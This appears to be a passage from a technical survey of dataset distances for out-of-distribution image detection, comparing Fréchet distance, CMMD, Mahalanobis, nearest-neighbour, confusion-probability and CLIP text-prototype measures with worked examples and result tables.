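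Suppose the two humps are two ID classes and the wide Gaussian is an OOD set. About 30% of the OOD images lie within 2 units of the midpoint, compared with only about 0.1% of the ID images. A detector that checks how close an image is to either class would catch many of these OOD images, but the FD between the two sets is zero. KID also misses the difference, because both distributions are symmetric around zero and so agree in the cubic features too. The true squared Wasserstein distance is about 5.4. Apart from sampling error, FD on fitted Gaussians is never larger than the true squared distance.

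The Fréchet distance can also miss differences between distributions in high-dimensional feature spaces. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from 512 images of noise and adjusted them to match the mean and covariance of an ImageNet reference set's Inception embeddings. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for 512 real ImageNet photographs held out from the reference set.

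Nobody builds OOD sets to match both the mean and the covariance of the ID data, and a natural set is unlikely to do so. The more realistic risk is that FD understates the gap more for some OOD sets than for others and so ranks them incorrectly.

### Why small samples look far away

The held-out photographs had an FID of 58.6, although it should have been close to zero because they came from the same dataset as the reference. It was higher because the Fréchet distance is estimated from sample means and covariances, whose random errors enter a squared distance and cannot cancel out.

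This bias can be estimated for two samples of n points from the same d-dimensional Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction and n much larger than d. The true distance is zero, but the mean term averages 2d/n and the covariance term averages about d(d + 1)/(2n). With 100 dimensions and 10,000 points per sample, these are 0.02 and about 0.5, so almost all of the bias comes from the covariance term, which grows roughly with the square of the dimension.

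For Inception embeddings, the covariance matrix has about four million entries. Berthet and colleagues note that the estimated matrix is rank-deficient when the sample has no more points than the embedding has dimensions, so it assigns zero variance to some directions. Chen measured the FID between two samples of real CIFAR-10 images and got 24.3 with 2,000 images per sample and 1.99 with 25,000. The FID was almost exactly inversely proportional to the sample size.

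Without a correction, an OOD set of 2,000 images would look farther away than one of 25,000 from the same distribution. Researchers who rank OOD sets by FD should draw the same number of images from each and compare them all with the same ID sample. Some bias remains even then, because the error in a sample mean depends on the variance as well as the sample size. The bias is larger for a set of varied photographs than for an equally large set of similar-looking digits.

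### The case against FID, and CMMD

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) include these weaknesses in a broader critique of FID, *Rethinking FID*. They object to its assumption that embeddings are Gaussian, the number of images it needs, and its Inception encoder, which was trained on about a million images in 1,000 classes. They propose replacing FID with CMMD, the squared MMD between CLIP embeddings, computed with a Gaussian kernel of width 10 and multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

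The main experiment compared two versions of Muse, a model that generates images from text and refines them in steps. One version ran all its steps and the other stopped early, which made its images worse. Three raters compared a pair of images for each of 1,633 prompts, and a version won if at least two raters preferred its image. Lower is better for all three scores.

| | Full Muse | Shortened Muse |
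|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

CMMD matched the raters' judgments, while FID and KID gave better scores to the worse images. In another experiment, Jayasumana and colleagues damaged images by randomly replacing about a fifth of the codes that a decoder uses to build each image. FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, but CMMD correctly worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. FID also needed more than 20,000 images to give a reliable value, whereas CMMD was consistent on small sets. For 30,000 embeddings, the Fréchet calculation took 7 seconds and the MMD calculation took 0.07 seconds.

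CMMD changes both the encoder and the distance, as *TRIG* (2026) points out, so these results don't show which change helped. KID is also an MMD, and on Inception embeddings it made the same mistake as FID, which suggests the encoder was the larger problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier combine the Fréchet distance with CLIP. The human comparison didn't include that pairing, so it is not evidence against their measure.

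The objection about Gaussian embeddings also applies to CLIP. In *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024), three tests reject normality for the Inception embeddings of 30,000 photographs, and the main paper reports the same result for CLIP embeddings of those photographs. One test put the Inception embeddings 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected for a Gaussian, but much of that distance comes from the large sample. Solving the test's formula for the underlying measure of tail weight gives a value that differs from the Gaussian one by about 15%. The embeddings are clearly not Gaussian, but rejecting normality doesn't show how badly FD will rank OOD sets.

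CMMD has a weakness of its own in the width of its kernel. Its CLIP embeddings have length 1, and on such embeddings a kernel this wide compares little more than the means. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski prove that, for a wide Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is approximately the squared distance between the means divided by the squared width. They didn't test CMMD, but putting in its width and scaling gives

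CMMD ≈ 10 × ‖average ID embedding − average OOD embedding‖²

All other differences together can add at most about 0.1. In the 60° example, CMMD is about 0.06 out of 40, while FD is 1.5 out of 4. Jayasumana and colleagues chose a Gaussian kernel because it can capture differences of every order, but a width of 10 largely removes this advantage. This would also explain why they found that width hardly affected CMMD's trends, since with any wide kernel CMMD ranks sets by the distance between their means.

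Later criticism of CMMD concerns its use of CLIP features. *Gram-MMD* (2026) reports that CMMD can confuse real and computer-generated driving scenes because it favors content over texture, and that its own texture-based measure agrees better with human ratings of damaged images. Favoring content is a fault when judging generated images but could be an advantage in OOD detection, where a computer-generated car should still count as a car. *M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP learned mainly from natural images, which is a more relevant concern for medical images.

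*CADMA* (2026) objects to single scores in general because FID and CMMD both combine the quality of generated images with their diversity. FD similarly combines differences in mean and spread between ID and OOD data. Suppose the ID data have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. One OOD set has mean 1 and the same standard deviation, and another has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. FD is 1 for both. A detector that scores inputs by their distance from the ID mean has an AUROC of 54% on the first set and 30% on the second, because the second set is concentrated more closely around the ID mean than the ID data are.

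### Transport without the Gaussian shortcut

Computing the Wasserstein distance directly from the embeddings would remove the blind spot, but it needs far too many images. According to Berthet and colleagues, the error of the estimate shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n points in d dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 10^154 times as many in 512. Points in a high-dimensional space are so spread out that few have a close match in another sample, even one from the same distribution. The error may shrink faster for real embeddings if they lie near a surface with fewer dimensions. Finding the exact transport plan is also slow, since the worst-case running time grows with the cube of the sample size.

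The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids most of this. It projects both sets onto a random line, sorts the projected points, pairs them in order, and averages the squared distances between pairs over many such lines. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and under mild assumptions the number of samples needed to estimate it does not depend on the dimension.

Berthet and colleagues use it on Inception embeddings as the Monge inception distance (MIND), with 100 to 1,000 lines. MIND separated real ImageNet images from generated ones with 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. They also tried to lower each score artificially by adjusting images to match the mean and covariance of real data. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value, an MMD with a Gaussian kernel to 12.2%, and MIND to 31.1%, so MIND was harder to manipulate but still vulnerable. MIND and MMD performed similarly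 at putting five stages of a generator's training in order.

These experiments concern image generators, but the method would work just as well for OOD sets. It would keep the sensitivity to shape that KID loses on unit-length CLIP embeddings, without fitting Gaussians.

### Adding a cost for labels

Everything so far ignores class labels. David Alvarez-Melis and Nicolò Fusi brought them into transport with the Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD), proposed in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020). The difficulty is that "cat" in one dataset and "lynx" in another are just names, with no obvious distance between them. Their solution was to represent each label by the distribution of the images that carry it. *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) gives the cost of moving an image x with label y to an image x′ with label y′. For squared distances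 it is

cost = (distance from x to x′)² + (Wasserstein distance from class y to class y′)²

Suppose the cat images lie at 0 and 2 and the lynx images at 3 and 5. The squared Wasserstein distance between the classes is 9. Moving the cat at 2 to the lynx at 3 costs 1 for the image and 9 for the label, or 10 in total. OTDD finds the transport plan with the lowest average cost under this rule. If each class is modeled as a Gaussian, the Fréchet formula gives the label cost.

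The second term requires a label for every OOD image. Some OOD sets have labels, such as the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, but a collection of noise or unsorted photographs has none. Treating the whole OOD set as a single class avoids this problem but can change the distance drastically. Suppose one ID class lies at −5 and another at 5, and the OOD images lie at −4 and 6. If the two groups of OOD images have separate labels, the image term and the label term are each 1, so the average transport cost is 2. If all OOD images share one label, the label term averages 51 and the total is 52, even though the images are unchanged. Creating labels by clustering the OOD images would similarly make the distance depend on the number of clusters.

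Even genuine labels raise this problem, because one dataset may have a single class for dogs while another has a class for every breed. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) uses sliced transport to speed up such comparisons, but the speedup doesn't help when labels are missing. For most OOD benchmarks, a distance computed from the embeddings alone is easier to apply consistently.

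### One number for any ID dataset

This ease of use is the main argument for the global view. FD needs only a mean and a covariance matrix from each set, with no kernel width to tune and no class labels, so a researcher can compute it the same way for ten ID classes or a thousand. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier value this generality and present their CLIP-based grouping as working for any set of ID classes without manual judgment, although they combine the global distances with class-aware ones.

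The formula for FD gives little reason to expect its values to be comparable across ID datasets, although supporters also hope that an FD of 0.5 from CIFAR-10 will mean the same as an FD of 0.5 from Tiny ImageNet. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in the ID and OOD data, but its mean is 1 higher in the OOD data. FD is 1 whatever the standard deviation is. A detector that uses the feature's value as its score has an AUROC of 92% if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only 56% if it is 5. FD can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't scale the difference in means by the spread of the ID data.

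Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, found a related problem in evaluating image generators. They increased Stable Diffusion's refinement steps from 15 to 50, which generally improved the images, and measured FID against six sets of real images. FID improved against the two sets of faces, which are tightly concentrated, but got worse against three of the more varied sets, including ImageNet. The trend still depended on the reference set when they changed the encoder or replaced FID with KID. The concentration of each set explained 71% of the differences in trend, though six datasets are too few for a precise estimate. The experiment did not involve OOD detection, but it is a reason to use FD to rank OOD sets against a single ID dataset and to be wary of comparing FD values across ID datasets.

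## Distances to the nearest known class

A classifier confuses a new image with one class at a time. If a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labels a pickup truck as a truck, it does so because the two look alike, however different a pickup truck is from a frog. A global distance compares the pickup trucks with all ten classes at once, so it also counts their difference from frogs. It can therefore place them far from the training data even though they are among the hardest images to detect as out-of-distribution.

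Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) found in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* that their network, trained on CIFAR-10, could not tell the new classes "pickup truck" and "bus" from its own automobiles and trucks. CIFAR-100 includes both leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10 classes such as cats and dogs, and oranges, which resemble none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A single global distance for CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't show how widely difficulty varies among its classes.

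*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) starts from the premise that a classifier's answer is meaningful only if the input is reasonably similar to the training samples. With a class-aware distance, an image counts as similar to the training data if it is close to any one class, however far it is from the others.

### Centroids and angles

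The simplest class-aware distance compares an image's embedding with every class centroid and keeps the smallest result. With z for the embedding and μ_k for the centroid of class k, the nearest-centroid cosine distance is the minimum over k of

1 − cos(z, μ_k)

The angular distance is the angle between an image and the nearest class centroid, which equals the arccosine of the largest cosine. An image at 30° from the dog centroid and 80° from the truck centroid has an angular distance of 30° and a cosine distance of 0.13. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use the angular distance on CLIP embeddings as one of their two class-aware distances.

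Averaging either the angle or the cosine distance over the OOD set gives a dataset distance. The two measures always rank single images in the same order, but their averages can rank datasets differently. Suppose every image in one set lies 45° from its nearest centroid, while in another set half the images lie at 0° and half at 80°. The mean angle is larger for the first set (45° against 40°), but the mean cosine distance is larger for the second (0.41 against 0.29), because cosine distance gives more weight to the distant images.

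A centroid represents a class well only if the class forms a single compact group. If the dog embeddings form two groups, at −3 and 3, their centroid is at 0, where there are no dogs, and an OOD image at 0 gets a distance of zero. Whether classes form compact groups depends on how the encoder was trained. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of related images together and pushes others apart. In *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022), it produced well-separated clusters when it used class labels and closely overlapping clusters when it didn't. CLIP learned from captions rather than from CIFAR's labels, so a CIFAR class may not form one compact group in its embedding space.

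### An example where the order reverses

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice between global and class-aware distance can matter. The ID data are the mixture from the Fréchet example, with one class following N(−5, 1) and the other N(5, 1). OOD set A follows N(0, 1) and lies in the gap between the classes. OOD set B is a new class whose embeddings follow N(5, 1), the same distribution as the second known class.

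The ID data as a whole have a variance of 26, so their standard deviation is about 5.1. A has the same mean as the ID data, so its FD is (5.1 − 1)² = 16.8. B's mean is 5 away from the ID mean, which raises its FD to 25 + 16.8 = 41.8.

An image in A is about 5 − |x| from the nearest class mean. Since |x| averages 0.8 for a standard normal variable, the mean distance is 4.2. Images in B scatter around the class mean at 5 and are on average 0.8 away from it, like ID images.

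| | Set A, between the classes | Set B, on a known class |
|---|---|---|
| FD | 16.8 | 41.8 |
| Exact squared Wasserstein distance | 17.9 | 42.9 |
| Mean distance to the nearest class mean | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| AUROC of a nearest-mean detector | 99.9% | 50% |

FD is much larger for B than for A, but a detector that scores images by their distance to the nearest class mean detects nearly all of A and does no better than chance on B. The exact transport distance gives the same wrong order, so the error does not come from the Gaussian approximation.

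The last two rows agree partly because they use the same formula, but B would still be hard for any other detector that uses this feature. Even a detector designed with full knowledge of B could only reject images near 5. It would rank the ID class at −5 correctly but do no better than chance on the ID class at 5, for an AUROC of 75%.

FD would still be 41.8 if B consisted of new photographs of the known class at 5, even though there would be nothing to detect. Unlike the distance to the nearest class, a global distance changes with the proportions of the known classes.

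However, ignoring class labels doesn't cause the reversal. MMD with a Gaussian kernel ignores them too, and how it ranks A and B depends on the kernel's width. With a width of 1, the squared MMD is 0.85 for A and 0.29 for B, which agrees with the detector. With a width of 10, it is 0.04 for A and 0.19 for B, which agrees with FD. With a narrow kernel, MMD mainly reflects whether OOD images have ID images nearby, whereas with a wide one it compares little more than the means. The example therefore supports measuring closeness locally, and class centroids are one way to do so.

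A class-aware distance can also be misleading when it is averaged. Suppose 80% of an OOD set lies on a known class and the other 20% lies 20 units from the nearest class mean. The mean distance is 4.6, slightly more than for A, but the detector does no better than chance on most of the images and its AUROC is only 60%. The share of OOD images that lie farther out than 95% of ID images would reveal the problem, but that share equals one minus the detector's FPR95, so it would measure the detector's performance rather than predict it.

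### Mahalanobis distance

The distance to a centroid treats every direction alike, though a class may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of the data's spread. Lee and colleagues used it in their 2018 detector, which fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class. For class k, the distance is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

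and the detector keeps the smallest value over the classes. Here Σ is the covariance of the training embeddings around their own class centroids, pooled over all classes. Like FD, this is a squared distance despite its name. If a class has a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 1 vertically, a point 3 units to the side of the centroid has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while a point 3 units above it has a distance of 9.

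The pooled covariance helps when a class has few images, but using it means assuming that all classes have the same shape. Winkens and colleagues instead give each class its own covariance. Lee and colleagues combined several layers of the network, but choosing the best combination would require labelled OOD data, so Winkens and colleagues use only the next-to-last layer.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD sets in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and split the distance into contributions from the directions of the embedding space. The OOD images were clearly farther from the centroids than the ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance. Both sets were about equally far from the centroids in the remaining directions, which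 together made up a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference.

The effect appears with set A if each embedding gains 500 dimensions in which both the ID data and A follow N(0, 1). The original dimension makes A's Mahalanobis distance about 17 larger on average than that of ID images. The added dimensions increase both sets' distances by the same amount on average, but also add random variation with a standard deviation of about 32, so the detector's AUROC falls from 99.9% to about 65%.

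To remove this noise, Ren and colleagues fit one more Gaussian to the whole training set without using the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

The relative Mahalanobis distance measures how much better an embedding fits one class than it fits the training data as a whole. The score is again the minimum over the classes. In the 500 extra dimensions, the class Gaussians and the overall Gaussian are identical, so their contributions cancel and the AUROC returns to 99.9%. In a similar simulation, Ren and colleagues got 83% with the plain distance and 100% with the relative distance.

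Its advantage on real images depends on the encoder:

| Encoder | ID data | OOD set | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet trained on the ID data | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| Wide ResNet trained on the ID data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% |
| CLIP without further training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 81.83% |
| CLIP without further training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 83.57% | 91.19% |
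| Vision transformer fine-tuned on the ID data | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| Vision transformer fine-tuned on the ID data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 98.82% |

Subtracting the overall distance helps most on CLIP embeddings, which contain many features unrelated to the ID classes. It no longer helps the vision transformer once that model is fine-tuned on those classes. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning leaves mostly features that separate ID from OOD images. This matters for dataset distances because researchers usually compute them on CLIP embeddings without fine-tuning, the setting where the plain Mahalanobis distance does worst.

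*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) solves the same problem by keeping only the directions with the most variance, enough to account for 95% or 99% of the total. A large encoder has many features that barely vary within a new dataset, and dividing by their tiny variances magnifies noise. For example, if a feature has a variance of 0.0001, a deviation of just 0.05 is five standard deviations and adds 25 to the squared distance. On three CLIP-type encoders and four ID datasets, discarding the low-variance directions beat both Euclidean and plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 averages over near or far sets. Both methods treat these directions as doing more harm than good, though neither paper turns its score into a distance between datasets.

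Differences in embedding length also cause problems for Mahalanobis distance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recount that it worked well on CIFAR but seemed unstable on ImageNet until researchers normalized the embeddings. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace its uneven performance across networks to strong variation in embedding length, which violates the assumption that each class is Gaussian. They scale every embedding to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians.

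Suppose a class has its centroid at (10, 0). An ID image at (15, 0) points in the same direction as the centroid but lies 5 units away, while an OOD image at (10, 3) lies only 3 units away. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 puts the ID image at the centroid and the OOD image 0.29 away, so the OOD image is now farther. Scaling would hurt detection if OOD images differed from ID images mainly in length. CLIP embeddings are usually already scaled to length 1 before distances are computed.

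A Mahalanobis dataset distance also needs held-out ID images as its baseline. With 512 dimensions, the training images have an average distance of exactly 512 from their own centroids, because the covariance is fitted to those same images. New images from the same classes have a higher average, about 1,080 if the training set has only 1,000 images in ten equal Gaussian classes. An OOD set with an average of 1,000 would then look distant compared with the training images, even though it is closer than new ID images. With 50,000 training images, the average for new ID images is about 518, and the problem nearly disappears.

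### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance uses neither centroids nor Gaussians. In 2022, Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed a detector that scores an image by the distance from its embedding to the k-th closest training embedding. In the example of the dog class with groups at −3 and 3, an OOD image at 0 is 3 units from the nearest dog, although it is zero units from the centroid.

This distance doesn't use class labels, but it behaves like a class-aware one because the closest training images usually belong to the class that the new image most resembles. In the earlier example, it would put A far away and B close. Bolluyt and Comaniciu point out that it takes a lot of computation on large datasets, because every new image must be compared with individual training images. Centroids need only one comparison per class.

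The distance also depends on k. With training embeddings at 0, 1, 2 and 10, an image at 10.5 has a distance of 0.5 for k = 1 and 8.5 for k = 2. If k is small, a single stray or mislabelled training image can make an OOD image look familiar. If k is larger than a small class, the distance for that class is measured to images from other classes. For a fixed k, distances are smaller when the training set is larger, because the neighbours are closer together. Ranking OOD sets therefore requires using the same training sample and the same k for all of them.

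*FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) uses neighbours in a way that adapts to how tightly the data are packed. It draws a ball around each reference embedding that extends to its k-th nearest neighbour, then checks whether a test embedding falls inside any of the balls. Precision is the share of test images whose embeddings do, so one minus precision could serve as a dataset distance. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, but it stops growing once every test embedding is outside the balls.

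Another of their measures, coverage, checks whether a test embedding is closer to some reference embedding than to its k-th nearest neighbour in the test set. An image's value therefore depends on the other images in the test set. This isn't a problem for a dataset distance, which requires the whole OOD set anyway, but it would be a problem for a detector that has to classify a single image without the others.

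### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues measured closeness to the known classes by how often a classifier confuses new images with them. They rejected two existing measures of difficulty. The openness score depends only on the numbers of training and test classes, so it does not reflect how similar the classes look. MMD with a kernel on raw pixels can detect similarity only between images that are almost identical.

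Their alternative, confusion log probability (CLP), requires classifiers that have trained on both datasets. The researcher combines the ID and OOD training images, keeps all of their class labels, and trains several classifiers on the result. These classifiers then assign probabilities to held-out OOD images. For each image x and class k, c_k(x) is the average probability over the classifiers. With m OOD images,

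CLP = log[ (1/m) Σ_x Σ_k c_k(x) ]

where x runs over the OOD images and k over the ID classes only. Suppose three OOD images have total ID probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01. The average is 0.11, so CLP is −2.2. Zero is the highest possible value and would mean that the classifiers assign every OOD image to the ID classes. More negative values mean a larger gap. Because the average comes before the logarithm, a few confusing images can dominate the result. Taking the logarithm of each probability first would give −3.2 in this example.

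Winkens and colleagues trained five ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise together, with a total of 486 classes. They computed CLP separately for each OOD class, which gives a range of CLP values for each dataset. They then measured AUROC for an ordinary network and one with contrastive training and label smoothing, a technique that encourages tight class clusters. Both used a detector that fits a Gaussian to each class.

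| ID data | OOD set | CLP of its classes | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, contrastive network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 81.3% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 82.0% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −12.3 to −7.6 | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | −15.7 | 99.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −8.6 to −6.4 | 87.8% | 95.6% |
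| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | −12.1 to −4.4 | 51.8% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | −15.1 | 53.9% | 99.9% |

CLP predicts detection performance well when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. Sorting the four OOD sets by the midpoint of their CLP range gives the AUROC order for both networks, though four sets are few and the midpoint is a crude summary. Results for individual CIFAR-100 classes also support the measure. The ordinary network did worse than random guessing on one class very similar to the ID classes. The contrastive network's advantage was largest, at 18 points, for images with a CLP between −5 and 0.

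With CIFAR-100 as ID data, a lower CLP no longer means easier detection for the ordinary network. Random noise has the lowest CLP, but its AUROC is barely above chance and ten points below that of the near set, CIFAR-10. The AUROC for Places365 is even lower.

A likely reason is that the classifiers used to compute CLP were trained on noise and easily learned to recognize it, while the network under test was not trained on any. CLP measures how well a network could separate two datasets after training on both, but a deployed classifier has trained on only one and may have discarded the features that would separate them. The contrastive network detects noise almost perfectly. This fits the explanation, because its training favors keeping more features.

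CLP does have the advantage of measuring similarity by how networks classify images. When Winkens and colleagues grouped classes by how often the networks confused them, the "orange" and "apple" classes of CIFAR-100 ended up closer to the house numbers of SVHN than to the other CIFAR classes, a result that would have been unlikely if similarity had been judged by class names.

To compute CLP, however, the researcher needs OOD images with class labels and has to train an ensemble, then retrain it for each new OOD set. The researcher could treat an unlabelled set as a single class, as was done with the noise, but this would lose the class-by-class detail. Adding a dataset can also change the CLP of the others, because all classes share a fixed total probability.

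The number of ID classes also affects the scale. Each training batch drew equally from the 486 classes, so a classifier with no information about an image should give each class a probability of 1/486. The image's CLP would then be −3.9 with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 as ID and −1.6 with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Equal CLP values therefore don't mean equal difficulty for different ID datasets. The networks make almost no errors on the datasets farthest from the ID data, and Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that the order of those datasets is only as reliable as the tiny probabilities used to compute it.

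### What class-aware distances miss

After a change in appearance, every image may still be closest to its original class and at almost the same distance from it. Suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1 in all of 100 dimensions, and a new camera shifts every embedding by 3 in one direction. The average distance to the class centroid rises only from 10.0 to 10.4, because the shift is small compared with the variation in the other 99 dimensions. Yet that one direction separates images from the old and new cameras with an AUROC of 98%. The Fréchet distance (FD) includes the squared difference in means, so the shift adds 9 to it.

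This insensitivity is often useful for OOD detection, but it is a drawback when the goal is to detect any change in the incoming images. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition of OOD that includes a familiar type of vehicle with an unfamiliar bullbar or trailer. The nearest class for such an object is still "vehicle", so a class-aware distance could easily miss it.

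The distance to the nearest class also doesn't include the direction of an image from that class. With ID classes at −5 and 5, an OOD set that follows N(10, 1) has a mean distance of 5.0 from the nearest class mean, slightly more than the 4.2 of set A. A nearest-mean detector catches almost all of both sets. An ideal softmax classifier for the two classes gives them similar probabilities for images near 0, but its highest probability rises the farther an image lies beyond 5. A detector that uses this highest probability therefore has an AUROC above 99.9% on set A and close to zero on the set around 10, where most images get higher probabilities than the ID data.

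The distance to the nearest class also depends on how finely the training data is divided into classes. Adding a third ID class at 0 would correctly reduce the mean distance of set A from 4.2 to 0.8, because A would then lie on a known class. But splitting an existing class into subclasses can also shorten the distance to the nearest centroid, even though the training images are the same.

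## Measuring the gap with image-text models

A class centroid depends on the photographs in the training set. If nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, the cow centroid lies partly in the direction of grass, and a cow on a beach looks farther from its class than it should. An image-text model such as CLIP can place a class in its embedding space from the name alone. The embedding of the word "cow" depends much less on the background, so the gap can be measured as a difference in meaning.

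The definition of an OOD image supports this view, since the meaning of the class names determines whether an image belongs to a training class. A wolf looks more like a husky than a chihuahua does, but only the chihuahua is a dog. A purely visual distance can easily get this wrong, whereas a model that has learned how people use the word "dog" has a chance of getting it right.

Names are also practical because they require no training images, and a new task needs only a new list of names. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) used 200 bird species as ID classes. The dataset has only about 30 training images per species, and the detector used none of them and still reached an average AUROC of 98.66% on four OOD sets.

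### From class names to a distance

A single prompt such as "a photo of a dog" gives one text embedding, which depends partly on the wording. To reduce this dependence, Radford and colleagues wrote 80 prompts for ImageNet, including ones for a blurry photo, a large object, and many objects. Averaging the 80 embeddings for "dog" weakens whatever varies between the prompts and keeps what they share, which is mostly the class. The average, scaled to length 1, is the text prototype.

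With z for an image's embedding and t_k for the prototype of class k, the image-text distance is

d(z) = 1 − max over k of cos(z, t_k)

If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "dog", 0.22 with "cat" and 0.17 with "truck", its distance is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier average this distance over an OOD set to get their second class-aware distance. It has the same form as the nearest-centroid distance but uses text prototypes instead of centroids.

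Averaging over more prompts doesn't always improve detection. With the larger of two CLIP models and ImageNet-1K as ID data, Ming and colleagues lowered their detector's average FPR95 from 38.17% with one prompt to 35.23% by averaging over five, which did slightly better than the 80 prompts. Averaging also can't resolve an ambiguous class name. The same "crane" prototype represents both the bird and the machine unless the prompt includes the intended meaning.

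### Why a matching name is still far away

A distance of 0.72 seems large for a correctly named dog. It results from the modality gap, a separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this gap on 5,000 photographs and their captions. The average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.82 apart, out of a possible 2.

Each kind of embedding occupies a narrow cone. Two random images had an average cosine of 0.47, and two random captions had 0.51. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is about equal to the squared length of the average vector. If all these figures describe the same embeddings, the average cosine between a random image and a random caption is

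(0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²)/2 ≈ 0.15

A matching name raises the cosine only moderately. In an experiment with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues found that 95% of ID images had a cosine above about 0.26 with their best-matching name. Two unrelated photographs are therefore often closer to each other than a photograph is to its own class name. An image-text distance of 0.7 cannot be compared with a centroid distance of 0.7, and the size of the gap can differ between encoders.

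Researchers disagree about the cause of the gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to initialization and contrastive training. An untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then preserves the separation, to a degree that depends on the temperature, which divides the cosines before the softmax. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a simulation that removed the proposed causes, including the separate starting cones, but still ended with a gap. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and calls it the "contrastive gap". The question was still under study in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

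The gap can change how OOD sets are ranked because it may not affect every image equally. If it added the same amount to every distance, the ranking would stay the same. If m is the average of the text prototypes, the cosine between an image z and a prototype t_k is z·m + z·(t_k − m). The first term is the same for every class but differs between images. An image with a large z·m is close to every class name, whatever it shows, and the image-text distance counts this as closeness to a class.

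### Maximum concept matching

The detector that Ming and colleagues proposed, maximum concept matching (MCM), removes this shared part. It divides the cosines by a temperature τ, applies the softmax over the ID classes, and uses the highest probability as the score:

MCM(z) = max over k of exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where s_k is the cosine with prototype k. The factor exp(z·m/τ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. What remains depends on how far the best match stands out from the other classes.

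The temperature decides which of the other classes matter. At τ = 1, the cosines differ so little that the softmax is nearly linear. With K classes, the score is about (1 + best cosine − average cosine)/K. At τ = 0.01, the value that CLIP learned during training, the score depends almost entirely on the closest rivals. Suppose the ID classes are husky, malamute and truck:

| Image | Cosines with the three names | Best cosine | MCM, τ = 1 | MCM, τ = 0.01 |
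|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky (ID) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.50 |
| OOD image, weak match to one name | 0.24, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.345 | 0.99 |
| OOD image, close to every name | 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.336 | 0.58 |

The highest cosine alone ranks the last image above the husky. The low temperature puts the husky below both OOD images because the husky and malamute labels split the probability. Only τ = 1 gives the husky the highest score.

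Ming and colleagues prove that, above some temperature, the softmax can't increase the share of OOD images accepted if an OOD image's second-best cosine is only slightly above the average. For their 100-class experiment, they calculate this temperature as 0.65, safely below the 1 they used. However, the calculation uses a threshold they give as about 0.011, and the values that round to 0.011, from 0.0105 to 0.0115, would give temperatures from 1.25 down to 0.46. Their measurements are more convincing. With plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist as the OOD set, the softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points, and τ = 10 gave a similar result.

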